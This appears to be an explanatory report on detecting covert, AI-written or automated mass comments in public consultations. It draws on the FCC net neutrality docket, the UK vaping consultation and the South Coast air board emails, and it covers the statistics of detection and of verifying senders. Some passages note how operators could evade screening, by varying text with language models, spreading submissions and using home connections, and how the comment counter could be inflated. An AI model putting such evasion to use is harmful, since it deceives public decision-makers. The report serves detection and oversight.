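# Detecting covert AI influence on public consultations, online deliberation and institutional decisions

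## What has to be shown before a decision can be called steered

Public bodies in most democracies hear from people before they decide. Regulators take comments on draft rules, ministries run consultations, cities open online forums, and review panels read statements from interested parties. AI tools can now write much of this input, under any name and in as many different voices as the operator wants. Covert AI influence means AI-generated or AI-shaped input whose origin, sender or scale someone conceals from the decision-makers.

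Suppose a regional air-quality board that normally gets a handful of emails on an agenda item receives 20,000 in the week before a vote on gas heaters. Nearly all oppose the rule, each gives a name and a home town, and no two are worded quite the same. The emails could come from real public anger, a trade group that made it easy for its supporters to write, a contractor with a mailing list and a language model, or some mix of these. The South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California faced something close to this in June 2025. Despite its title, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* leaves open how the campaign used AI and lists other pressures on the board. A finding that such emails steered a decision rests on several facts, each of which has to be proved separately.

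### How input becomes a decision

In the United States, federal agencies make most of their binding regulations by notice and comment. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites "interested persons" to send "data, views, or arguments", as The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) explains. Staff add the comments to the rulemaking's official online file, called a docket, usually on Regulations.gov, and must consider them before the agency issues a final rule.

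An agency can take a comment into account without following it. Reeve Bull of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* that an agency need only show that it considered the point and give a reasoned explanation for its choice. Repeating an argument does not add legal weight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises the public in *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that "the comment process is not a vote". According to the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), agencies have to answer distinct arguments rather than individual comments, and they may give an argument the same weight whether one person makes it or ten thousand do.

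In principle, then, a flood of near-identical letters should affect a federal rule no more than one letter would. But concealed input can influence the process in other ways. A fabricated study or an invented hardship can end up in the agency's reasoning if staff fail to check it. A large volume of comments can cause delay. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, points out that AI can word one idea in many ways, which makes it harder for agencies' software to group similar comments, and that this might appeal to advocates who want to stall a rule. Comment totals also reach reporters and legislators, who have no duty to ignore them.

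Those totals can mislead even when no AI is involved. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe trying this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had also cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000.

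Government consultations in countries such as the United Kingdom work somewhat differently. A department publishes a paper with a list of questions, and people answer by web form or email. Officials or a contractor sort the answers into themes and write a summary, often with percentages for and against, and ministers then publish a response. Because those percentages can reach the decision-maker directly, fake respondents may matter even if they add no argument.

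In an online deliberation, participants also react to each other. On Polis, a popular deliberation platform, people post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on everyone else's, and software groups the participants by how they voted. The organisers take the resulting map of opinion to a council or ministry. A few dozen accounts run by one operator could change how the software groups participants. Their posts could also change the minds of real participants, whose votes would then be genuine but have a covert cause.

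A committee such as a grant review panel hears from few people and reads closely, so the volume of submissions matters little. Its decision may be strongly influenced by one persuasive letter from an expert who does not exist, or by a slanted summary from the AI tool that staff use to condense the papers.

### Origin, identity, coordination and effect

Whatever the setting, an investigator has four things to find out.

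- **Origin:** did a machine write the text?
- **Identity:** does the named sender exist, and did that person agree to the submission?
- **Coordination:** does one actor stand behind many senders?
- **Effect:** did the input change the outcome?

Machine authorship, a genuine sender, coordination and an effect on the decision can each occur without the other three. A student might have a chatbot write a comment on a fisheries rule and file it once under a made-up name, only for the agency to ignore it. In that case, only machine authorship is present. A nurse who writes to a hospital regulator in her own words about night staffing is a genuine sender, but she acts alone and the regulator changes nothing after reading her letter. A lobbyist who writes a letter without AI and sends it under 3,000 names from an old customer list, without asking the customers, is running a coordinated campaign,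 but it has no effect if the board votes as it already intended. A retired engineer who fears a former employer might write alone, under a false name, to point out an arithmetic error in a cost estimate. If the agency corrects the estimate and drops the rule as a result, the letter has changed the decision.

To call a decision steered by covert AI influence, one must show that AI produced the messages, that the messages affected the decision, and that something that mattered to the people deciding was concealed. In practice, the concealment will usually be a false name or a hidden organiser. If a text classifier flags half the emails in the board's inbox, that is evidence only that AI wrote them. If a named sender is phoned and has never heard of the rule, that is evidence that the name was false, but either a chatbot or a junior employee could have written the message. The effect on the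 decision is likely to be the hardest to establish, since board members also hear from lawyers, colleagues and industry, and some had made up their minds before the first email came.

A comment can also change a decision without causing harm. The engineer's letter improved the decision, and a machine-written comment from a fictitious person could do the same if its argument were sound and the agency checked it. The agency would still be wrong about who made the comment. That error matters a good deal when the comment relies on personal experience or professional standing, and less when anyone can check the calculation.

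### The three categories of comment

US administrative lawyers divide the problem by type of comment. ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), which outside consultants prepared for the conference, has three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Far more comments than the agency normally gets, e.g. thousands where a few dozen would be typical. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation orchestrates identical or nearly identical ones. | Coordination |
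| Computer-generated | Software, rather than a person, produces the content. | Origin |
| Falsely attributed (also "fraudulent" or "malattributed") | The comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it. | Identity |

None of the three categories describes a comment's effect on the decision, and a single comment can belong to all three. The categories differ greatly in how objectionable they are. According to The Regulatory Review, everyone who took part in the ACUS project agreed that filing comments under stolen identities is wrong, but they disagreed about the other two categories. Some wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns, arguing that rulemaking is not a public vote and the letters only add work. Others thought agencies could learn something from the letters about public values, or about how readily people will comply with a rule. A few thought even bots could be useful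 for finding typos, broken links and wrong legal citations in a draft. ACUS did not try to settle the disagreement and advised agencies on managing all three.

A mass comment campaign is lawful when real people agree to send the letters. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Higgins of Louisiana, describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process". It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software, including AI, rather than from a human. Whether a comment fits that definition depends on how "substance" and "primarily" are read. If a farmer supplies the facts and the objection and a chatbot writes every sentence, the substance is arguably still the farmer's, but a detector that works on wording would classify the comment as machine-written.

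Large dockets are not in themselves a sign of AI either. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted published rulemaking comments on Regulations.gov and found an average of roughly 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Much of that growth came before chatbots could write a usable comment. Most of the volume comes from a few dockets with very large, mobilised responses. Dockets with six-figure totals remain rare but are becoming more common.

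The older literature on how much to worry needs to be read with some care. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article that grew out of the ACUS report, found no crisis and no evidence of widespread substantive harm to rulemaking, but it appeared some months before ChatGPT. Its finding was reassuring partly because agencies read comments for substance, and fake comments seldom had any. Brookings warned early on that once AI can make a false comment look like evidence, staff may lose the ability to tell valid submissions from malicious ones and start to discount them all. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest senders look the same to the receiver, and it would do damage even if no fake comment changed a rule.

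### Help with writing is not deception

Using AI to write a comment does not in itself mislead anybody. In an example from the Brookings essay, a person tells a chatbot to support a proposed rule on fireworks because fireworks can be traumatic for young children and pets. The chatbot organizes the comment and sets its tone, but the position and the reason are the person's own. The Administrative Procedure Act, which established the notice-and-comment process, requires only that the commenter be a "person", regardless of who or what drafted the comment. People have long had lawyers, associations and better-educated relatives write for them.

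Some people would not comment at all without AI help. A warehouse worker with weak English may know more about a hazard than anyone at the agency but have no practical way to put that knowledge in the professional format that tends to carry weight. The same is true of someone who has dyslexia or cannot type for more than a few minutes. Moving public comment online brought in people whom evening meetings had shut out, including carers, shift workers and people with disabilities, as the planner Kelly Hickler notes in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. A rule against AI text would exclude some of them again. A California State Assembly committee had this concern in mind when it considered amending *SB 1159* (2026), the California Legislature's bill on AI and public participation, to expressly preserve a natural person's ability to use AI.

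Readers of a comment ordinarily assume that the named person holds the view, that the experiences described happened, and that forty letters from forty neighbours come from forty neighbours. A comment is deceptive when it makes any of these assumptions false. AI help with grammar and structure doesn't do that, but it is deceptive for a sender to keep a chatbot's invented story about a burned child, or for one resident to file letters in the names of the whole street. This would be equally true of handwritten letters, and AI mainly makes such letters easier to produce.

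Advocacy platforms are a harder case. A supporter clicks a link and ticks two or three boxes, AI writes a letter unlike any other in the campaign, and the supporter sends it. The sender is real and has agreed at least to the general position, perhaps without reading the text. But a board member who opens 5,000 differently worded letters will probably suppose that 5,000 people sat down to write. Christopher Cabaldon, the California state senator behind SB 1159, argues in Planning Magazine that public engagement depends on some friction, because the effort of commenting shows officials how much people care, and AI can reduce that effort to zero. He has a point, but the old form letter took hardly any effort either, and anyone could see it was a form letter. The problem is undisclosed coordination, which varied wording hides and a test of origin would not find. A label naming the organiser would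 restore most of the lost information and still let supporters use the tool.

### How often a test is wrong

Any test for machine-made text makes mistakes. Its **detection rate** is the share of machine-made items that it correctly flags, and its **false-positive rate** is the share of human-written items that it wrongly flags. A developer can measure both on texts of known origin, and can usually lower the false-positive rate by setting a stricter threshold for flagging, but the test then misses more machine-made text. The **base rate** is the share of all items that are machine-made. It depends on the docket rather than the detector, and an agency seldom knows it.

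The base rate matters more than most people expect. Take a docket of 10,000 comments and a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the base rate is 5%, there are 500 machine-made comments, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 190 of the 9,500 human ones. Of the 640 flags, about 70% are right. Now leave the detector alone and lower the base rate to 0.5%. It flags 45 of 50 machine-made comments and 199 of 9,950 human ones, so that only about 18% of the flags are right. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

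*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

An agency that threw out every flagged comment in the second docket would discard 199 human-written comments in order to remove 45 machine-written ones. Some of those 45 could well have come from people like the warehouse worker, who had something to report and needed help writing it down.

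## Traces of automation in the submission records

An agency can learn a good deal about a docket before judging whether a machine wrote any particular comment. Each submission is recorded with its text, a name, a time of arrival and usually an email address, and the server may also log the sender's network address. Software that files comments in bulk tends to leave patterns across thousands of these records. Simple tools can find many of these patterns. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), ACUS advised agencies to adopt software that groups duplicates.

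The best-studied docket is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging extra for fast delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. This was five years before ChatGPT, and the people behind the bulk filings used templates, scripts and lists of names. The docket is therefore a fair test of how well screening detects simple automation, and it gives some idea of what a language model would change.

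### Comparing the texts

The easiest check is exact matching, in which software counts the comments that are identical apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation. The data scientist Jeff Kao, writing on HackerNoon, counted the duplicates among the 22 million FCC comments and found 2,955,182 distinct texts. Exact matching misses a copy if the sender adds a sentence or changes a word.

Near-duplicate matching allows for small edits. One common method splits each comment into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs that two comments share by the number of different runs in both together. Suppose one resident writes "Please keep the ban on gas heaters in new homes" and another writes "Please keep the ban on gas heaters in all homes". Each sentence has eight runs. They share six, from "please keep the" to "gas heaters in", and have ten different runs between them, so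 the score is 0.6. A one-word change lowers the score less in a long letter. In the middle of a 200-word letter, it alters only three of the 198 runs, and the score is about 0.97. But if a third resident writes "Do not drop the rule against gas heating in newly built houses", the score against the first sentence is zero, although the two mean much the same.

The number of comments counted as duplicates also depends on the similarity threshold. In *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) analysed 21.7 million comments for the Pew Research Center. They used cosine similarity, which compares the characters in two texts, and treated a score of 0.95 or more as a match. Two copies of a letter with the sentences in a different order scored 0.98, so they matched. A one-sentence comment and the same comment with a short second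 sentence scored below 0.95, so they counted as different. By this measure, only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total.

Those figures are evidence of organised campaigns but not of fraud. The most common text, a letter from battleforthenet.com in favour of the rules, had 2.8 million copies. The other six texts opposed the rules. Fortune (2017) reported that Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or close parallels but considered many of them legitimate mailing campaigns.

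Clustering by meaning can group comments that share few words. A program converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program then looks for dense groups of vectors. Kao's analysis found more than 1.3 million comments with the same underlying structure, and Quartz printed some of them. One sender wanted "to urge the commissioners to overturn Obama's order", while another wrote "I strongly recommend the Federal Communications Commission to undo Tom Wheeler's plan". Both comments continued with the phrase "to control the Internet". The two full comments contain 41 different three-word runs, of which they share only six. That gives a similarity score of 0.15, so a near-duplicate check would have treated them as unrelated.

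Someone had apparently filled in a template, taking each phrase from a short list of alternatives. The number of possible comments grows quickly this way. In an example from *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), six blanks with three, two, four, five, three and four options yield 1,440 comments, and another template had 419,904 combinations. A template alone does not establish fraud, because a real person could have chosen the words and signed the result. But the lack of repetition in the 1.3 million comments was suspicious. Benton Institute's *How a bot made 1 million comments against net neutrality look genuine* points out that people writing over a million versions of so specific a message would almost certainly have repeated one at least once.

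After setting aside form letters and suspected fraud campaigns, Kao had about 800,000 comments left. Ryan Singel of Stanford used these for *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), and 99.7% of them favoured keeping the rules, according to Stanford CIS's *#NetNeutrality*. This figure covers only people who wrote their own letters, so it leaves out the opinions of people who sincerely signed form letters.

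The 2017 template had a fixed set of slots that an analyst could recover, but a language model can write comments without a template. If it words every comment differently, exact matching finds nothing and near-duplicate matching finds very little. Clustering by meaning would probably still group these comments, since they make the same argument, but it would also group them with comments from independent people who happen to agree. A cluster would therefore be a reason to check the other fields in the record.

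### Times, addresses and answers

Timestamps can link comments that have been reworded enough to defeat exact text matching. The FCC's system received 86,237 comments in a single second, at 7:18:04 p.m. on May 24, 2017. No two were exactly alike, though most began by describing the writer, in varying words, as a voter worried about internet regulation. Hitlin and colleagues also list a batch of exactly 86,237 comments from six days earlier, so someone may have uploaded the same file twice.

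A burst like this shows that someone uploaded comments in bulk, which can be innocent, as when an advocacy group collects letters on its website and submits them in one file. The largest burst, 475,482 comments in one second on July 19, consisted almost entirely of variations on the battleforthenet.com letter. Slower surges are even weaker evidence. More than 2.1 million comments arrived from May 8 to 12, just after the comedian John Oliver asked television viewers to write in, and 1.4 million arrived on July 12, when activists held a day of action.

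Analysts can also check email addresses by comparing their domains with lists of services that provide throwaway accounts, and by counting how often each full address recurs. Over 8 million FCC comments used disposable addresses, and together with comments from repeated addresses they made up 57% of the docket. The address example@example.com appeared 7,513 times, and 9,190 comments gave an address with no @ sign. The FCC had a system for confirming addresses, but only 3% of comments had definitely gone through it. However, the form warned people that their details would be public, so a cautious citizen might well have given a false address.

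Shared network addresses can be stronger evidence. Thousands of submissions from one internet (IP) address within an hour suggest a single machine, or a few machines running the same script. But many people in an office, at a university or on a mobile network can also share one address, so staff need to know what kind of connection it is. A commercial data centre is a more suspicious source than a library. Outsiders can seldom run this check because agencies rarely publish the addresses, and the FCC data that Pew downloaded did not include them.

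In consultations that use a questionnaire, the pattern of answers can also be a clue. Some questions on a web form appear only after a particular earlier answer. A script that sends data straight to the server may skip that logic and submit a combination that no one could have entered through the form, such as a shop's sales figures from someone who said they do not own a shop. It may also answer the same three questions every time and leave the rest blank.

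All of these checks still work when every comment is worded differently, but a careful operator can evade them by spreading submissions over several weeks, routing them through home internet connections and opening ordinary email accounts. This costs more than varying the text, which a language model now does for almost nothing.

### How New York traced the FCC comments

The FCC's public records were not enough to establish who had sent the comments. An organisation's form letter might have been submitted by its supporters, a contractor or a stranger who had copied it. New York's attorney general, who could compel people to hand over documents, subpoenaed 14 organisations in October 2018. BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* names groups on both sides, including the industry coalition Broadband for America and the pro-neutrality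 group Fight for the Future. The attorney general's office then estimated that up to 9.53 million comments had used real people's identities without permission.

The office published its findings in May 2021. It concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press report. They came from three main sources:

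- Broadband for America paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal.
- A 19-year-old in California filed more than 7.7 million comments against it.
- Investigators could not trace a further group of more than 1.6 million, also against repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

Fraud on this scale therefore occurred on both sides. Without the subpoenas, it would have been hard to tell how the industry campaign worked. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, and hired six lead generators, which are marketing firms that collect consumers' contact details. The firms were supposed to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards. Nearly all of them instead fabricated consent, reporting that people whose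 names and addresses they already held had joined the campaign. One firm copied details that had been stolen in a data breach and posted online.

A fraudulent comment with a real name, a real address and the text of a form letter looks just like a lawful campaign letter, so duplicate screening could not have told them apart. According to internal documents, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law. The report nevertheless criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

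The contractors paid the penalties. In 2021 Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and to change how they ran advocacy campaigns. Fluent alone was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments. Three more firms settled for $615,000 in 2023, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported:

| Firm | Part in the FCC campaign | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| LCX | Made up responses for 1.5 million consumers | $500,000, of which $100,000 went to the San Diego District Attorney |
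| Lead ID | Made up responses for another 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | Passed on more than 840,000 fake responses from firms it had hired | $85,000, of which $21,250 went to Colorado |

The investigators also found that several of these firms had run other campaigns, which produced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. LCX made up the consumer responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal office that manages offshore energy. The investigators discovered these campaigns by following the contractors from the FCC case to their other clients.

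### The UK consultation on smoking and vaping

In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) consulted the public on plans for a "smokefree generation" and for curbing youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 (76%) as fraudulent submissions by bots. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath described this in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They used the department's published reports and its reply to a freedom of information request, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

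The department has given only a general account of its method. It treated responses as fraudulent if the data did not fit the path of a person filling in the form by hand, and said these responses were often exact duplicates that arrived at high speed from a small number of IP addresses. Three of the checks above therefore supported the same conclusion, which is much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Outsiders cannot confirm the result, however. As Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) recounts, DHSC refused to release the metadata, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and Maani and Gilmore say they could not independently verify the classification.

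All 90,835 flagged responses contained only multiple-choice selections, and all but two answered just three questions. Over 99.9% of that group opposed restrictions on disposable vapes and reported hearing about the consultation through social media.

Removing the flagged responses reversed the headline result. Of the 27,921 responses that remained, 79.6% (about 22,225) supported restrictions and about 5,696 did not. If all the flagged responses are counted as opposed, opposition rises to roughly 96,530 of 118,756 responses, or 81.3%, which matches the figure Maani and Gilmore report.

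| Responses counted | Total | Support restrictions | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 118,756 | 18.7% | 81.3% |
| Without those DHSC flagged | 27,921 | 79.6% | 20.4% |

This calculation assumes that every remaining respondent took a side on the vaping question. If so, about 16,500 false responses, less than a fifth of the number that arrived, would have been enough to erase the majority. A smaller and slower campaign could have reversed the result and been much harder to notice.

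Several headlines went further than this evidence. The Guardian and *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) both attributed the responses to AI bots. Maani and Gilmore describe automated responses but do not identify the technology. A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and programmers could have written one long before language models existed. The responses contained no written answers, so there was no text for an AI detector to examine. Someone may have used a chatbot to write the script, but nothing published so far indicates that.

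No one knows who was responsible, either. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and they note that the tobacco industry has used mass submissions before. But they say they cannot determine source, intent or commercial sponsorship from the information they have. DHSC left the flagged responses out of its analysis, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. A spokesperson said that the department's controls had "worked effectively in this case". That seems fair, though the flagged responses were crude. The 27,921 remaining responses passed the same checks, but this does not prove that they are genuine.

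### Washington State's tax sign-ins

Washington State's legislature lets anyone register as "pro" or "con" on a bill before a committee hearing. The online form asks for a name, address and contact details, and includes a CAPTCHA to stop bots. There appears to be no check that the details are true, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). In February 2026 the legislature was considering SB 6346, a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. By the day before the House hearing, there were more than 100,000 sign-ins against the bill and fewer than 10,000 marked "pro" or "other", according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026).

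The fraud was discovered because the false names included prominent supporters of the tax. State Senator Victoria Hunt, a co-sponsor of the bill, found herself listed twice as an opponent. A union official, Adam Glickman, learned that someone had signed him in at 4:32 one morning while he was asleep. Nearly 200 people contacted the House about the problem, and staff then searched the list for repeated names, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. The committee's chair, April Berg, told the hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported. In Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), Berg said that the House's chief clerk was investigating and that the state attorney general had been told.

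The 19,000 duplicates are not necessarily fake, although FOX 13 Seattle described them as "fake sign-ins". A name may appear twice because two people share it or because one person clicked twice. The campaign group Invest in Washington Now, which supports the tax, acknowledged that some repeats could be common names but said that others appeared 50 or even 100 times. Repeats on that scale are much harder to explain innocently. The group also said that it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins, though it had checked only the opposing side.

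*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, examines both sides and reaches a different conclusion. Its analysis of 123,289 sign-in records found odd overnight activity among supporters as well. No name was repeated among the 934 people who signed in for the tax between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20. The post estimates that about 60 repeats would be normal and infers that someone had worked from a prepared list. After removing names that appeared only overnight, it still counts about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters.

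The analysis is a useful check on one-sided counting, but its tests are weaker than they look. If *n* people draw their names from a pool of *N* equally common ones, the expected number of different names is *N*(1 − e^(−*n*/*N*)). A pool of 7,000 would give the 60 repeats that the blogger expected among 934 people. A pool of 250,000 would give fewer than two on average, and none about one time in six. The blogger concedes that the finding fails for a pool of roughly that size, which is not implausible in a state of about eight million people. The other main test treats a low overlap between overnight and daytime names as suspicious. But most people have no reason to sign in twice, so someone who signs in at 2 a.m. would usually be missing from the daytime list. The night-time spike remains odd and would justify a look at the server logs, since the public records contain no IP addresses.

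*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign against the tax as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The evidence from the House and Invest in Washington Now gives little support for that. It consists of impersonated people, repeated names, odd hours and sign-ins only seconds apart. GeekWire reported that the group itself suggested automated sign-in tools, which could be ordinary scripts. Paid workers are another possible explanation, since they can solve CAPTCHAs by hand for a few dollars per thousand. A sign-in requires no written argument, so the sender did not need a language model.

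### The Regulations.gov counter

Inflating the comment total on Regulations.gov took even less effort, since the site added whatever headcount a commenter typed in. Marcum and Haddad compared archived copies of the site's code to find out when this ended. The headcount question was still on the form at 12:15 p.m. on September 4, 2026, and gone by 3:14 p.m. Six days later the General Services Administration, which runs the site, changed the counter's description to refer to submissions received, including unpublished ones.

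The agency left the old totals in place. To see whether others had used the loophole, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules from the previous 20 months and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. The two numbers were close for most rules. But a maintenance order for one Airbus model had 656,575 comments received and four posted, and a Copyright Office rule on royalty payments had 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated those totals, though they could think of no other explanation.

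A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can have an ordinary cause. The EPA often posts a single copy of a letter that it received thousands of times. The docket for its rule on which waters federal law protects listed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. It also contained 47 entries for mass comment campaigns, which probably account for much of the difference. Anyone citing a total from before September 2026 should therefore compare it with the posted count and look for mass campaign entries.

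## Asking the people whose names are on the comments

Screening the net neutrality docket could not separate forged comments from lawful campaign letters, but the people named on them could have quickly said whether they had authorized them. Agencies and reporters who suspect false names therefore often ask the people named.

To do this properly, staff list every named sender once, however many comments carry the name, and draw people from the list at random. If they pick out the strangest comments instead, the result applies only to strange comments. They contact each person by a route that does not depend on the comment, such as a phone number from voter records or a letter to a street address they have looked up themselves. An email address on the comment may reach nobody, or the forger, if the forger made it up. Staff then show each person the text and ask whether they wrote it or let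 someone send it for them. If 30 out of 100 people say no, the best estimate is that about 30% of the names are false, which would be 6,000 in a list of 20,000.

### The South Coast emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which dealt with gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have set targets for manufacturers to raise electric heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with a fee on each gas appliance sold, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths, but opponents objected to the cost for households and the strain on the power grid. In June 2025 the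 board voted the rules down, 7 to 5, and sent them back to a committee.

Before the vote, more than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times used public records requests to trace them to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells advocacy campaign software it advertises as AI-powered. According to the newspaper's report, which Government Technology republished, public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the emails or how much they cost.

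Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had already described the campaign with some pride in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters", quickly and on a technical subject. Clevinger said the firm had approached more than half a million people from its own database. The district amended its proposal halfway through, so they ran a second round, which brought in three times as many messages. Anyone who responded to both rounds would have sent two emails, so the 20,000 messages may have come from far fewer people. On these figures, CiviClick got roughly one message for every 25 people it approached, which is possible without forgery, though the figures come from people advertising their own success.

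How far the campaign used AI is still disputed. Clevinger told Campaigns & Elections that CiviClick had sent personalised messages instead of standard form letters, which seems like a task for a language model. He has since denied to both the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that the firm used AI tools in this campaign. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. In the article, the company says its AI platform normally asks a supporter a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and writes an email around the answers. The platform also predicts who is likely to respond to a campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district has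 not concluded that AI wrote the emails.

District staff had other reasons to be suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. That may only mean that the platform sends mail on its users' behalf, but the thank-you email is harder to explain if the sender knew what they were signing. After a review of wording and metadata, which Planning Magazine mentions, the district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had submitted a comment or authorised anyone else to send one.

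Five people replied. Two confirmed that they had sent letters, and three knew nothing about them. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had not sent the emails.

### What five replies are worth

The district told reporters that it had too few replies for a definitive conclusion about the whole batch of 20,000 emails. Its caution was justified, because three out of five is too small a sample to support a claim that 60% of the batch, or 12,000 emails, was forged.

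If the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of false names would run from about 15% to 95%, or from roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails. The interval starts there because, if the true share were 14.7%, three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5% of the time. It ends where three or fewer would be just as rare, at 94.7%. Adding the Sierra Club's four denials would give seven out of nine and an interval of 40% to 97%. But the two sets of replies should not really be combined, because it is unclear how the campaigner chose whom to contact, and he worked for one side of the dispute.

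For larger samples there is a simple formula. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, one needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

replies. Since *p* is unknown, the safe choice is 0.5, which makes *n* largest. A margin of five percentage points then takes 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385 replies after rounding up. The size of the docket hardly matters. Adjusting for a list of exactly 20,000 people lowers the figure only to 377.

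The table shows how the interval would narrow if 60% of respondents kept denying their comments. The last column is the number of people the district would have to contact if the reply rate stayed at five in 172.

| Replies | Denials | 95% interval | People to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% | 172 |
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% | 688 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% | 3,440 |
| 385 | 231 | 55% to 65% | 13,244 |

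An agency with a narrower question needs less evidence. One credible denial is enough to show that a false comment got into the docket. If 100 randomly chosen people all reply and confirm their comments, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the names are false.

### The people who do not reply

All of this assumes that the people who answered were typical of those who did not. In the South Coast check, 167 of the 172 people did not reply. The share of false names among the 172 could be anywhere from 1.7% (3 of 172), if all 167 had sent genuine emails, to 98.8% (170 of 172), if none had. This range comes entirely from the missing replies and does not include sampling error.

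Differences in who replies could bias the estimate in either direction. A person who learns that a stranger has used their name may be angry enough to write back, while a genuine sender may see no need to. But an invented person cannot reply, and someone who has never heard of the air district may take its email for a scam. The effect can be large. If people with a false email in their name were three times as likely to reply as genuine senders, the observed odds of three denials to two confirmations would have to be divided by three. That gives odds of one to two, or a true share of 33%. If genuine senders were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be 82%.

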